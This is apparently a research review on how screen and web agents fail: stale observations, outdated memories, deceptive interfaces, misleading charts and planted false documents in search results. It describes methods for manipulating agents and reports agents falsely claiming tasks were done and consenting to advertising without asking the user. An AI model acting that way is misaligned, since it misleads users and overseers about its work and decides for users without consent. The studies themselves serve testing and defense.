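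An agent that operates a computer screen typically takes a screenshot, reasons about it for several seconds, sends a click or some text, waits, and takes the next screenshot. The application keeps running throughout. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, published in November, divide this cycle by four events: a change in the environment, the arrival of an observation, the moment the agent's decision becomes final, and the application's receipt of the action. Two responses that take equally long can fail for different reasons:

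- Missed: the evidence disappears before the agent observes it.
- Stale: the agent decides from an old observation although a newer one is available.
- Invalidated: the action is right when the decision becomes final, but the state changes before the action arrives.
- Late: the action arrives after the opportunity has closed.

An agent can fail because it acts too late, which a faster model may fix, or because it misses an event, which calls for more frequent observation. Chen and Wang ran the same tasks under three conditions to tell such failures apart. In the paused condition, the interface freezes while the agent thinks. In the replayed condition, the agent receives the same changing screenshots as in a live run, but the task still accepts an action that was right for the first screenshot. In the live condition, the correct action can also change or expire. A gap between paused and replayed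 runs would mean that the changing images confuse the agent. A gap between replayed and live runs means that the right response changed or expired while the agent was working.

In one task, an agent using Qwen3.8-27B had to click a notification before it vanished. The agent succeeded in every paused and replayed trial. It also chose the right target in the live trials, but failed all of them because it took 5.3 seconds to respond and the notification lasted 4 seconds. A benchmark that waits for the agent to respond would miss this failure.

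In another task, the same agent met the deadline but still missed a moving balloon every time, because it clicked where the balloon had been. Chen and Wang then kept the model call and click timing fixed and changed only which screenshot supplied the coordinates. When the balloon moved at 4 pixels per second or faster, clicks based on the first screenshot always missed and clicks based on the latest always hit.

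Running the model again on a newer screenshot seems the natural remedy, but it often failed. The table gives successes in 100 trials:

| Change on the screen | Keep the action | Restart the model | Update the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
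| Login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

Restarting worked when the screen changed once and then stayed the same. With the slowly drifting balloon, restarting made an otherwise successful agent fail, which Chen and Wang attribute to the extra delay of up to 6.1 seconds. Updating takes about a thousandth of a second, because a small program replaces the coordinates or the code without calling the model. But someone has to specify which detail may go out of date, and Chen and Wang tailored the program to each task. Updating also can't help when the right action changes, as in a trading task where a signal to buy became a signal to sell.

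The remedy for late actions is less computation. Chen and Wang's controller, Chronotope, cut the 27B model's median response time by 85.5% compared with Agent S3, an existing screen agent, mainly by having the model write less. With 8 seconds to respond, Chronotope succeeded in every trial and Agent S3 in none.

### Software that watches the screen

Most screen agents wait a fixed time after each action before looking at the screen again. In the official agent scripts for OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, this wait ranges from 0 to 10 seconds. No single wait suits every step. In one set of runs, the screen took a median of 1.2 seconds to settle after an action, but the slowest 1% of cases took about 16 seconds or more.

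Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, propose proactive perception, in which the software around the agent decides when it should look. Their system, NightWatch, runs a small vision model alongside an unmodified agent. The small model answers a fixed set of questions about the screen, such as whether a dialog has appeared or whether the agent's target is still there. Simple rules then use the answers to do three things:

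- interrupt the agent's reasoning when an important change appears;
- cancel an action whose target has moved or disappeared;
- take the next screenshot as soon as the screen has settled.

In a color-matching game, for example, the agent decided to click a cyan swatch, but the swatches rotated during the 5.8 seconds it took to produce the click. NightWatch canceled the click, which would have landed on orange, and the agent solved the task with its next click.

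The clearest gain is in time spent outside the model's own reasoning, which fell from 197 to 133 seconds per task for an agent using MiMo-V2.6-Flash on 100 desktop tasks. Total time fell by only 8%, because reasoning takes up most of it, and the success rate was about the same (68.0%, compared with 66.3%). The share of steps in which the screen changed between the screenshot and the action fell from 17.4% to 8.3%. Few of these changes affected the target, and the share of actions mismatched because of those that did fell from 1.2% to 0.8%.

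The evidence for higher success is weaker. On 49 web tasks with pages that change by themselves, success rose from 39.5% to 44.2% with MiMo-V2.6-Flash, a gain of seven successes in 147 runs, and stayed at 34.7% with Qwen3.8-27B. When Su and colleagues rebuilt the ordinary two-second wait in their own software, it scored 33.3%. That is 6.2 points below the original version of the same method, a larger difference than the reported gain. The evidence that canceling actions prevents bad clicks is stronger. With cancellation switched off, the target had changed in 15.9% of targeted actions, compared with 3.6% for the full system.

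A cruder check can make an agent less successful. PUSV, an earlier method, compares pixels before each click and makes the agent decide again if too many have changed. On live dashboards, the agent succeeded in 14 of 27 runs with PUSV, compared with 19 without any check. Su and colleagues explain that comparing pixels can't distinguish a routine refresh from a change that matters.

Watching the screen also doesn't make the agent think faster. On 21 of the 49 web tasks, the agent failed in every run, with or without NightWatch. On these tasks, the model took about 9 seconds to generate its output for each step, and by then the message or game position it was responding to had often changed.

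### Files that change after the agent reads them

Text that an agent has read stays in its context even if the source changes. In an example from *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026), an agent reads in a shop's configuration file that orders of 100 or more ship free. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50. When a user asks whether an order of 60 qualifies, the agent answers no.

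Liu and colleagues tested how agents handle outdated observations with 40 questions adapted from HotpotQA. The agent read a file containing a false fact, and the software immediately restored the true version. In one condition, the old text stayed in the context and the agent was not told of the change. In another, an alert told the agent that the file had changed. A third required the agent to view the differences between the two versions before answering. The researchers' own system, Concord, either replaced the old text in the context with the new text or removed it and had the agent read the file again.

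| Treatment of the old text | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tokens used, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left in place | 20 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 1.56 million |
| Alert | 26 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 1.66 million |
| Required comparison | 36 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 38 of 40 | 2.65 million |
| Concord | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 1.42 million |

The alerts helped mostly when they prompted the agent to reread the file. GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread the file and in 6 of the 22 where it didn't.

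Concord got a perfect score when all the edits went through a channel that it monitors, but it would miss an edit made by some other program. It also does not update any summary or plan that the agent has already written from the old text.

An agent's notes can keep misleading it after they go out of date. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) found this in *Computation, Not Memory* with an agent that moves files. Background events show the agent that a file's lock has switched, but not whether it is now on or off, so the agent has to work that out from the history. When a new event made an earlier note wrong, the agent barely responded to the event if it acted without reasoning again. If it did reason again just before acting, its action followed the event. Updating the source text may therefore have little effect if the agent acts directly from its notes.

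### Memories that outlive their source

An agent's record of what worked can go out of date, just as its record of what failed can. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin et al., 2026) had agents complete a task, changed the tool without telling them, and then gave them a similar task. In one case, a calendar service renamed its "attendees" field to "guests". The tool's description showed the new name, but many agents copied their earlier call. The service accepted the call, ignored the unknown field, and saved the event without participants.

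Across six models, agents with outdated experience succeeded 49% of the time even when the tool's description listed the current fields or values, while agents new to the task nearly always succeeded. In a harder version, the documentation gave the range of a value but not its meaning, such as whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest. Agents then succeeded 63% of the time without experience, 100% with current experience and 23% with outdated experience. With complete documentation, 347 of 348 failed runs ended with the agent reporting that the task was done.

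Experience also made most agents stop checking. At most 6% of experienced agents searched the documentation before their first change, whether or not their experience was current. Announcing the update barely helped. Reading the saved record back afterward helped, but it more than doubled the number of model calls. When the researchers wrote the history themselves and included one checking step, agents copied the check along with the call, and most of the harm disappeared. Studies that use handwritten histories may therefore underestimate the problem. Developers might reduce it by saving a check with each procedure.

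Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, built a similar memory. Suppose an agent looks up the owner of a phone number, sends that person money, and saves the payment address. If the number later passes to someone else and the agent reuses the saved address, it pays the wrong person. Ren and Zhang's system saves each answer with the facts that support it, such as the link between the number and the address. Before the agent reuses an answer, software rereads those facts without calling the language model. If any have changed, the agent solves the task from scratch.

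They tested it with Qwen3.8-27B in simulated payment, phone, email and music apps. Each task ran six times, and in one version the underlying data changed without notice after the third run. The results below are for the last three runs:

| Memory | Success, data unchanged | Success, data changed | Actions on a wrong target after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 68.9% | 1 of 849 |
| Saved notes, unchecked | 83.4% | 18.4% | 143 of 849 |
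| Saved notes, checked before use | 80.7% | 70.6% | 1 of 849 |

Using notes without checking them worked best while nothing changed and by far the worst after a change. On these figures, checking the notes gives a higher success rate than not checking them once about one saved task in 20 has changed. After a change, checking was only slightly more successful than having no memory, but each success cost 26% less.

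Giving notes an expiry date is simpler than checking them, but a short expiry time wastes work and a long one leaves errors in place. In a test with changes at irregular times, the success rate after a change was 70.1% with notes that expired after three runs and 89.1% with a version of the checked memory that also showed the agent which facts had changed.

The main system relies on checks that people wrote for known types of task. When the model wrote its own checks for 87 unfamiliar tasks, its success rate after a change was 55.9%, almost the same as without memory (55.2%), though at lower cost. A check can also be too narrow. For example, a check that rereads the play counts of only the three most-played songs will miss a song that jumps to first place from further down. If an answer depends on many records, rereading them all can take as much work as solving the task again.

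An agent that has to choose which memories to check may choose badly. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave agents six inherited notes and let them inspect the source records of two. One note warned against repeating a discount that had lost customers, but a later record had withdrawn the warning. Agents inspected that note's source in about a fifth of runs, less often than if they had chosen at random, and followed the outdated warning in 116 of 150. When the experimenter used one of the two checks on that note, agents nearly always accepted the correction, and the number of decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 of 150.

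Showing the date of the latest record beside each note made no clear difference. In a related test, telling agents to prefer notes that limit a possible action raised the number of correct decisions from 16 out of 150 to all 150. However, the outdated warning in that test was about the action that the situation made tempting, so agents might still fail to check other kinds of outdated notes.

### Hiding old observations

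Updating the context requires software that detects every change. Checking facts before use doesn't, but someone has to know which facts the answer depends on. Hiding old observations requires neither, so it is less precise. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, replaced all but the five most recent rounds of search results with placeholders and kept the agent's reasoning and tool calls. They call the hidden results "stale" because they are old, even if their content is still true.

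Their results therefore concern clutter more than outdated facts. Hiding a page doesn't correct a conclusion the agent has already drawn from it, and a result that went out of date within the last five rounds stays visible. The agent can reopen a hidden page, but it gets the saved copy, which wouldn't show any later change.

Hiding old observations often helps when the context is cluttered. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions with a fixed collection of documents, it raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 62.9% to 74.6%, though the model made about 54 more tool calls per question. Measurements of attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its context, suggest that hiding works because it mostly removes text the model has stopped using. On average across three models, 54% of attention went to the model's own earlier reasoning and 26% to observations, mostly recent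 ones.

Hiding old observations harms the agent when the model would still have used the evidence in them. The agent then has to search again and may not find the same evidence. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, hiding corrected about three wrong answers for every right answer it made wrong, but for the stronger GPT-OSS-120B the numbers were about equal. Accuracy fell from 80.7% to 79.6% for Tongyi-DeepResearch on BrowseComp-Plus, and from 72.8% to 68.0% for GPT-OSS-120B on GAIA, a test of general assistants. The GAIA scores all fit a set of 103 questions, so that drop is probably five questions.

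Zhang and colleagues conclude that hiding helps most when a model of moderate ability has a good search engine, and stops helping once the model can ignore irrelevant text. The pattern has exceptions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Max gained 3.8 points on BrowseComp-Plus despite starting at 80.5%, and GPT-OSS-120B gained 8 points on another search benchmark. Developers would have to test the effect on their intended tasks, since a model's strength alone doesn't predict it.

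## Cluttered and deceptive screens

A screen can mislead an agent even when it is up to date. A pop-up can cover the button the agent needs, an advertisement can look like part of the page, and a chart can make a small change look large. The way the agent reads the screen partly determines which of these cause trouble.

### Pictures and page structure

Some agents receive only a screenshot, and the model answers with the coordinates of the point it wants to click. Others receive the page's structure as text, taken from its HTML or from its accessibility tree, a shortened version of the page that browsers produce for tools such as screen readers. The model chooses from a list of buttons, links and text boxes. Many agents combine the two, for example by drawing a box around each element in the screenshot.

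An agent that sees only a screenshot can overlook a faint close button or click slightly to one side of its target. An agent that reads the page's structure can find the button more easily, but it may lose the layout that shows which label belongs to which button, and it can't read words stored as an image. It may also act on elements a person couldn't reach. In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that the agent BrowserUse, when run without images, clicked on elements behind open pop-ups.

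*SusBench* (Guo, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on live websites with added deceptive elements. It tested Claude Sonnet 4 both in Anthropic's own agent, which gave the model only screenshots, and in BrowserUse, which also gave it the page's elements as text. With screenshots alone, Claude fell for 34% of pop-up ads and 16% of ads disguised as ordinary buttons. In BrowserUse, it fell for 7% of pop-up ads and 53% of disguised ads.

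The recorded screens may explain both results. On the UPS website, BrowserUse drew a box around a pop-up's hard-to-see close button. On the Starbucks website, it drew a box around a fake button near the real checkout button but left out the small word "Advertisement" above it. However, the two agents are different programs, so other differences between them could also explain the results. After Guo and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, no difference between agents on a single type of deception was statistically significant.

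Giving an agent both text and images is not a general defense. Ersoy and colleagues ran three agents with and without images. With images, all three completed fewer tasks, two became easier to deceive, and one became harder to deceive.

### Faults that nobody intended

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RealGUINoise*, tested seven agents on the ordinary nuisances of using a computer or phone. Their 207 tasks consist of 172 on copies of real websites and 35 in Android apps. They created 42 types of noise in four groups:

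| Kind of noise | Examples | Average loss in Pass@3 |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Slow loading, an incoming phone call | 35.3% |
| Logical | Ambiguous or contradictory labels | 26.7% |
| Behavioral | A test that the user is human | 23.1% |
| Visual | Low-contrast text, a cookie banner | 16.0% |

Pass@3 is the share of tasks that an agent completes at least once in three attempts. Each agent tried every task three times with noise and three times without, taking at most ten steps per attempt. All the agents used GPT-5.5 except Anthropic's, which used Claude Opus 4.8.

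Every agent performed worse with noise. The relative loss was 13.8% for OpenManus, 16.6% for Self-Operating Computer (from 85.6% to 71.4%), and 42.9% for WebVoyager (from 31.3% to 17.9%). The phone agent AppAgent had the largest loss, 78.6%, completing 14 of 35 tasks without noise and three with it. The other phone agent, Mobile-Agent-E, also completed 14 without noise but completed nine with it. Both used the same model, so the difference may come from the software around it, although a gap of six tasks could also be due to chance.

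Pass@3, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, can make an agent look more robust than it is. If an agent's chance of success in each attempt falls from 60% to 40%, it loses a third of its successes. But if the attempts are independent, its Pass@3 falls only from 94% to 78%, a relative loss of 16%. A user who runs the task once would face the larger loss.

The limit of ten steps has the opposite effect, because an agent that recovers from a distraction may run out of steps. In one shopping task, an agent looking for a white dress clicked a deceptive banner, landed on the wrong page, looked for the dress in the page's source code, and then returned to the search box. It had just submitted the right search when it reached the limit. People completed a sample of the noisy tasks within ten steps, so the tasks are possible under the limit, but every detour leaves an agent fewer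 steps to finish. This may be one reason interruptions and delays did more damage than changes in appearance.

The effects of individual types of noise varied far more than those of the four groups. Blurring the page and removing its color did almost no harm, while an incoming call on the phone reduced the success rate to zero. But each type had only about five tasks, so the figures for single types are rough.

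Safety scores also fell for every agent. Wu and colleagues listed unsafe actions and consequences for each task and measured the share of runs that avoided them all. Anthropic's agent fell from 98.6% to 78.6%, Mobile-Agent-E from 100% to 80.0%, and AppAgent from 100% to 54.3%. Part of this drop comes from the test's design, because some types of noise add a trap that the clean page lacks. For example, a banner may lead to a page reading "You are hijacked!", and reaching that page counts as unsafe. The scores therefore show how often agents fell for the traps, but not that noise makes agents more reckless in general.

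### Measuring a change of route

Wu and colleagues also wanted to know how much noise changes the path an agent takes. Their action difference rate (ADR) is:

ADR = (S + D + I)/N

N is the number of steps in the clean run. S, D and I are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions that turn the clean run into the noisy one. A step consists of an action and the relevant state of the screen before and after it, and GPT-5.5 judges whether two steps match. If the clean run has four steps and the noisy run has the same four plus one to close a pop-up, the ADR is 1/4 = 0.25. If the agent reaches the same goal in the noisy run in four entirely different steps, the ADR is 1.

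The average ADR ranged from 0.79 to 1.34 across the seven agents. It was 0.81 even when the agent succeeded both with and without noise, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that success can hide substantial instability. However, they don't report the ADR between two clean runs of the same task. An agent that searches for a product in one run and browses to it in the next would get a high ADR even without noise. They ran every clean task three times, so they could calculate the ADR between clean runs without new experiments.

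When the only noise was a heavy shadow behind the text, successful runs had an average ADR of 0.24. A shadow doesn't change which steps work, so ordinary variation on those tasks was probably no higher than about 0.24. If other tasks vary as little, noise accounts for most of the 0.81. This is weak evidence because there were so few tasks for each type of noise.

A high ADR isn't necessarily bad, because closing a pop-up adds a step even when it's the right action. Self-Operating Computer had the highest ADR and completed the most tasks under noise. AppAgent had the lowest and completed the fewest, possibly because it often gave up early. Under the formula, an agent that did nothing would have an ADR of 1, which is lower than Self-Operating Computer's.

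### Interruptions on the desktop

Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, applied nine disturbances to each of the 369 desktop tasks in OSWorld. General-purpose models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed only about 4% to 11% of the tasks without any disturbance, so they had little to lose. The UI-TARS models, which their developers trained to operate screens, give a clearer picture:

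| Condition | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | UI-TARS-72B-DPO | UI-TARS-1.5-7B, retrained, with onlooker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 24.2% | 22.4% | 27.8% |
| Pop-ups | 10.3% | 15.5% | 21.5% |
| Changed screen resolution | 11.7% | 14.3% | 12.5% |
| Marks on the screen | 23.3% | 20.4% | 27.3% |
| Subtitles | 22.8% | 19.3% | 26.5% |
| Overlapping windows | 19.3% | 18.9% | 21.2% |
| Accidental click | 22.5% | 14.4% | 24.4% |
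| Minimized application | 20.8% | 15.2% | 24.5% |
| Lost network connection | 22.0% | 19.8% | 23.1% |
| Login check | 10.5% | 9.4% | 20.2% |

Pop-ups, a changed resolution and a login check each reduced UI-TARS-1.5-7B's successes by more than half. The effects of marks and subtitles were so small that they could be due to chance. Accidental clicks reduced the larger model's successes by about a third and the smaller one's by 7%, so size alone doesn't protect an agent. All these models are old and weak by the standards of late 2026, and the disturbances could rank differently for newer ones.

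In the recorded runs, UI-TARS-1.5-7B made three kinds of mistake. First, it clicked on pop-ups even when its target was in full view. Second, after an accidental click opened a Help menu, it focused on the menu instead of the file it was creating, and in another run it blamed its own last action when a window disappeared. Third, it kept trying to do the task when the network was down or the computer asked for a password it didn't know. In terms of the formal model, the second mistake comes from assuming that only the agent's own actions change the state.

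As a remedy, Sun and colleagues retrained the model on disturbed screens and added an "onlooker", a second copy of the model that describes each change on the screen in words. The onlooker also compares the first screen with a list of known faults and requests a restart if it finds one.

This reduced the share of successes lost to pop-ups from 57% to 23%, but didn't help when the screen resolution changed. Across all nine disturbances, the average loss fell only from 25% to 20%, so a large part of the improvement comes from the model being better at the tasks in general. The large gain on login checks may come from the fresh start, which removes the obstacle instead of teaching the agent to deal with it. The 128 training tasks came from the benchmark, which may have raised the scores.

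### Designs meant to steer the user

Dark patterns are interface designs that mislead or pressure people into choices that benefit the site's owner. A shop may add a warranty to the cart without asking, or show a large button for accepting cookies and hide the one for rejecting them behind several clicks. In a 2024 review by the US Federal Trade Commission and consumer protection networks in other countries, nearly 76% of the websites and apps examined used at least one possible dark pattern (cited by Ersoy and colleagues).

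Deceptive designs are usually aimed at people, and unlike prompt injections, they don't give the agent instructions. Some show accurate information, such as a box that is already ticked, which the agent only has to notice and untick. Others hide information, such as a fee, or present it misleadingly, as when an advertisement looks like a checkout button.

*SusBench* covers nine kinds of dark pattern in 313 tasks on 55 websites, most of them places to buy something. A browser extension inserted the dark pattern while the page loaded, and it recorded whether the person or agent fell for it. Guo and colleagues tested five agents and 29 people, whom they told only that they were taking part in a shopping study. Of the 29, 25 believed that the websites themselves had produced the dark patterns. The table shows how often each kind worked, leaving out the cases in which a person or agent never responded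 to it:

| Dark pattern | People | Three agents with screenshots and page elements | Two agents with screenshots only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden information: a fee appears only after a click | 82% | 91–92% | 85–91% |
| Preselection: a paid extra is already chosen | 56% | 63–87% | 76–81% |
| Trick wording: "I do not want no notification" | 53% | 48–57% | 56–66% |
| Disguised ad | 40% | 31–55% | 16% |
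| Pop-up ad | 14% | 0–7% | 34% |
| Confirm shaming: the refusal is worded to cause guilt | 15% | 6–13% | 3–17% |
| Forced action: an app download seems compulsory | 8% | 8–9% | 15–17% |
| Fake social proof: invented popularity | 9% | 6–7% | 7% |
| False hierarchy: the paid option stands out | 0% | 0% | 0–5% |

Overall, the dark patterns worked on people 32.5% of the time and on the agents 31.7% to 37.6% of the time, with no statistically detectable difference. The agents used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The human participants were young, well educated and used to shopping online. Other people might do worse, since earlier research cited by Guo and colleagues found older and less educated consumers easier to influence.

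The most effective dark patterns were unobtrusive. An agent can get past a guilt-inducing message by choosing "no", but to avoid a preselected extra it has to notice something that doesn't block its progress. Many participants said they dismissed offers by reflex without reading them, which works against pop-ups but not double negatives.

In its figure for hidden information, the benchmark counts an agent as deceived if it never clicks a line such as "See extra fee of the product". But an agent told to put a product in the cart may have had no reason to click. Not clicking is a failure if the user would have wanted to know about the fee, as most shoppers probably would, but it is more a failure to look for evidence than a false belief.

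### Capable agents that take the bait

Ersoy and colleagues built TrickyArena, a set of websites on which they could turn 14 dark patterns on and off. They tested six agents, all using GPT-4o in the main experiment, on a shop, a news site, a streaming service and a health portal. Agents fell for a single dark pattern in 41% of runs on average. The rates ranged from 12% for Agent-E and 15% for WebArena to 69% for BrowserUse and 72% for Skyvern.

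The agents that seemed safest were often just bad at the tasks. WebArena completed only 31% of tasks even without dark patterns, compared with 76% for BrowserUse. The researchers watched 50 runs in which one of the weaker agents failed the task but avoided the dark pattern. In most, the agent got stuck or gave up before the dark pattern could take effect.

A better measure is the share of runs in which the agent completes the task and avoids the dark pattern. All six agents did badly on this measure, scoring between 13% and 22%. Three of the agents were tested with different models, and they averaged 17% with GPT-4o, 19% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 24% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

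TrickyArena and *SusBench* seem to give conflicting results on which dark patterns work. In TrickyArena, the most effective category was obstruction (52%), which makes the unwanted choice the easy one, and the least effective was sneaking (34%), which includes the hidden warranty. In *SusBench*, agents usually got past obstacles but missed whatever was hidden. Some of the difference comes from TrickyArena's weak agents, which seldom got far enough for sneaking to work. Sneaking succeeded 74% of the time against Skyvern but never against VisualWebArena, which completes few tasks. The obstacles also differ. Refusing cookies takes several clicks in TrickyArena, while *SusBench* usually offers a way out on the same screen. The models in *SusBench* were also mostly newer.

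Several dark patterns together can defeat an agent that resists each one alone. BrowserUse ignored an advertisement asking for political donations when it was the only dark pattern on the page. When three pop-up obstacles were added, it opened several at once, clicked on things behind them without a clear plan, and pressed "donate now". Ersoy and colleagues examined only two such cases in detail, so they can't tell how often this kind of confusion causes agents to fail.

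### Warnings and human oversight

Ersoy and colleagues tested three warnings, each added to the end of the task. The first was a request to be careful about dark patterns, the second included examples, and the third included the name of the dark pattern on the page and instructions for avoiding it. With the third warning, agents still fell for the dark pattern 43% of the time, down from about 63% without a warning. The other two helped less. The test covered only two tasks, and an operator would have to know what is on the page beforehand to write the most effective warning.

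A warning can't help much if the agent notices the manipulation and continues anyway. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six agents on 16 kinds of dark pattern and recorded separately whether each agent mentioned the manipulation and whether it avoided it. The agents often failed to recognize the dark pattern, and some that did recognize it put finishing the task first. In one example, an agent using GPT-4o was told to subscribe to a content creator. A confusingly worded box led it to believe that subscribing required consent to personalized advertising, and it consented without asking the user.

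In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues had people watch an agent and let them stop it and take over. The pairs avoided more dark patterns but still fell for some. Watching the agent narrowed people's attention and took mental effort. People failed because they relied on habit and shortcuts, while agents failed because they followed the procedure on the screen without questioning it.

Because people and agents have different weaknesses, having both check a screen should help, but only a little where both are weak. In *SusBench*, people miss hidden information about 82% of the time and agents about 91%. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss it about 75% of the time. For pop-up ads, the same calculation gives about 5%, using the rates for people and for agents that see only screenshots.

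How well asking for approval works depends on how the user responds. OpenAI's agent often asked for confirmation during the *SusBench* tests, but Guo and colleagues had another model answer for the user, and it approved every request. The agent's results therefore resemble those for a user who approves everything, and a more attentive user might have stopped some of the mistakes.

### Misleading charts

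Dark patterns usually work through the buttons and boxes that an agent can use. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (Li, Han and colleagues, October 2026) studies misleading charts instead. Each of its 140 tasks has two versions with the same goal, pages and available actions, which differ only in whether a chart includes a misleading feature.

The agent opens a dashboard, reads the chart, and submits a decision on a form, such as which region should receive priority or whether a case is serious enough to pass on. One option follows from the true data, another follows from the false impression the chart gives, and a third is irrelevant. The charts came from earlier collections of misleading charts, and reviewers checked that a careful reader could still work out the right answer. One wildfire chart, for example, makes the current risk look low by combining historical and modern records that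 aren't comparable.

The misleading charts lowered the success rate of 13 agents by more than 34 percentage points on average. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 80.0% to 37.1%. Of the 112 tasks it completed with the clean chart, it failed 62 with the misleading one, and in 56 of those it chose the option that the chart falsely suggested.

That last figure helps to rule out chance. Some of the 62 failures might also have occurred on a second run with the clean chart, but random errors would probably be spread more evenly over the two wrong options. The result doesn't show how often agents misread charts in general, because the researchers chose charts that were likely to mislead and made the decision in each task depend on a chart.

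GPT-5.4 also showed few outward signs of doubt, such as hesitation or extra checking. It took only 0.16 more steps per task with a misleading chart than with a clean one.

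## False pages in search results and the comparison of sources

An agent that searches the web can usually compare several pages, so it can catch a false claim on one page if others contradict it. This ability is hard to test on the real web because researchers don't know how many pages on a topic are false, and a model may already remember the right answer.

### One false article in an invented web

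Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, avoided both problems by testing agents in four invented worlds. GPT-5 wrote 15,476 articles on 77 websites about laws, court cases and companies that don't exist. The experiment then ran as follows:

1. The researchers drew questions with exact answers from each world's list of facts.
2. GPT-5 tried to answer each question four times without searching. The researchers discarded every question it got right at least twice, which left 587.
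3. Each tested model could run searches, which returned ten results each, and open any article in full. Its prompt warned that some sources were unreliable and asked it to compare several.
4. In half the runs, the software placed one false article at the top of the first search's results. All the true articles remained available.
5. Each model answered every question ten times with the false article and ten times without it.

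One question is about the maximum penalty under an invented law on AI agents in financial markets. At least four articles on different sites give the true figure, $2.5 million. The false article gives $8.7 million, cites a study that doesn't exist, and presents the true figure as a common mistake. An agent that reads the false article first can therefore assume that every later article that contradicts it is repeating that mistake.

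| Model | Correct, normal results | Correct, false article first | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 72% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 65% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 86% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% | – |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |

The two smallest models could hardly do the task, so their scores don't measure the effect of false articles. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Some of the ordinary articles in the normal condition also contained false claims.

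People using the same search tool on 50 of the questions answered 98% correctly with normal results and 93% with the false article, so the questions remained solvable. The comparison may favor people somewhat, because they saw each question in both conditions and could have remembered an answer from the first time.

The agents barely searched more when the false article was present. GPT-5 averaged 6.61 tool calls with it and 6.45 without it. In one run, GPT-4o searched once, read the false article, and answered $8.7 million with 90% stated confidence. The models' confidence generally stayed high while their accuracy fell sharply, so an operator couldn't have used confidence to identify the wrong answers.

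Reading more articles would not have been enough by itself. In some runs, GPT-5 opened five or six, including true ones, and still answered $8.7 million. Shah and Ozgur suggest that agents treat a high position in the search results as a sign of reliability. Their experiment can't confirm this, because the false article always came first.

### False documents in research reports

A deep research agent plans an investigation, runs many searches and writes a long report. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (July 2026) tested two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker. They ran each with three models (DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro) on 100 research tasks. For each task, they chose a false conclusion, generated documents that supported it, and added some of them to the agent's search results.

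In a chemistry task, the documents describe a nonexistent setting in a simulation program. According to them, the setting is new, solves the user's problem and has been adopted by 92% of research groups. Comparing sources is harder here than in *Synthetic Web*, because few people will have written that a setting they've never heard of doesn't exist. The agent has to notice that the setting is missing from the program's own documentation.

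A report counted as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion. No report did so without the added documents. With one false document, an average of 54.7% of reports did so across the six combinations of program and model. The average peaked at 61.0% with three documents and was 58.3% with five, so most of the increase came from the first document.

The position of the false documents in the search results made almost no difference. Agents adopted the false conclusion in 66.2% of reports when these documents came first and in 64.5% when they came last. This is evidence against Shah and Ozgur's explanation, although order may matter more to an agent that opens one or two articles than to one that reads the whole list.

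The timing of the false documents mattered far more. The rate was 40.5% when they appeared in the first search, 44.2% in later ones, and 85.5% in the last search before the agent wrote its report. An agent that reads a false document early may still find evidence against it, or drop it while summarizing.

All three models had previously rejected these same documents. Zhu and colleagues included a document only if five models with search tools all judged it false when asked to check it. The models could therefore find these particular errors when looking for them was their only task, but because the documents were selected this way, the result doesn't show how often models recognize false pages in general.

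The researchers also tested Google's Gemini Deep Research, which endorsed the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one false document and in 54% when given three. They couldn't alter its search results, so they supplied the documents as local files. The agent may have trusted these more than web pages because they seemed to come from the user.

Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026), in *DeepStress*, also from July, went further and replaced the search engine with a language model that wrote one document in response to each query. They could then control separately whether a document looked trustworthy, whether it was relevant, and whether it was true. They tested 12 systems on 400 questions, half from HotpotQA and half from BrowseComp-Plus, with up to 100 searches per question. The table shows five of the systems when the documents looked trustworthy and were relevant, but only some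 were true:

| System | Correct, all documents true | Correct, half true | Correct, all false | Wrong answers, all false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, medium reasoning | 81.0% | 68.2% | 30.5% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 63.2% | 40.8% | 24.2% | 8.2% |
| GPT-5 nano, medium reasoning | 82.8% | 66.5% | 23.8% | 44.0% |
| DR-Tulu | 59.8% | 43.9% | 11.1% | 59.1% |
| Search-R1 | 80.2% | 51.0% | 10.5% | 89.5% |

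In the remaining runs, the system declined to answer, used up its searches or didn't answer in the required form. With reasoning set to high, GPT-5 mini rarely gave a wrong answer because it usually kept searching until it reached the limit. Search-R1, a smaller model trained to search, answered every question whether or not its documents were true.

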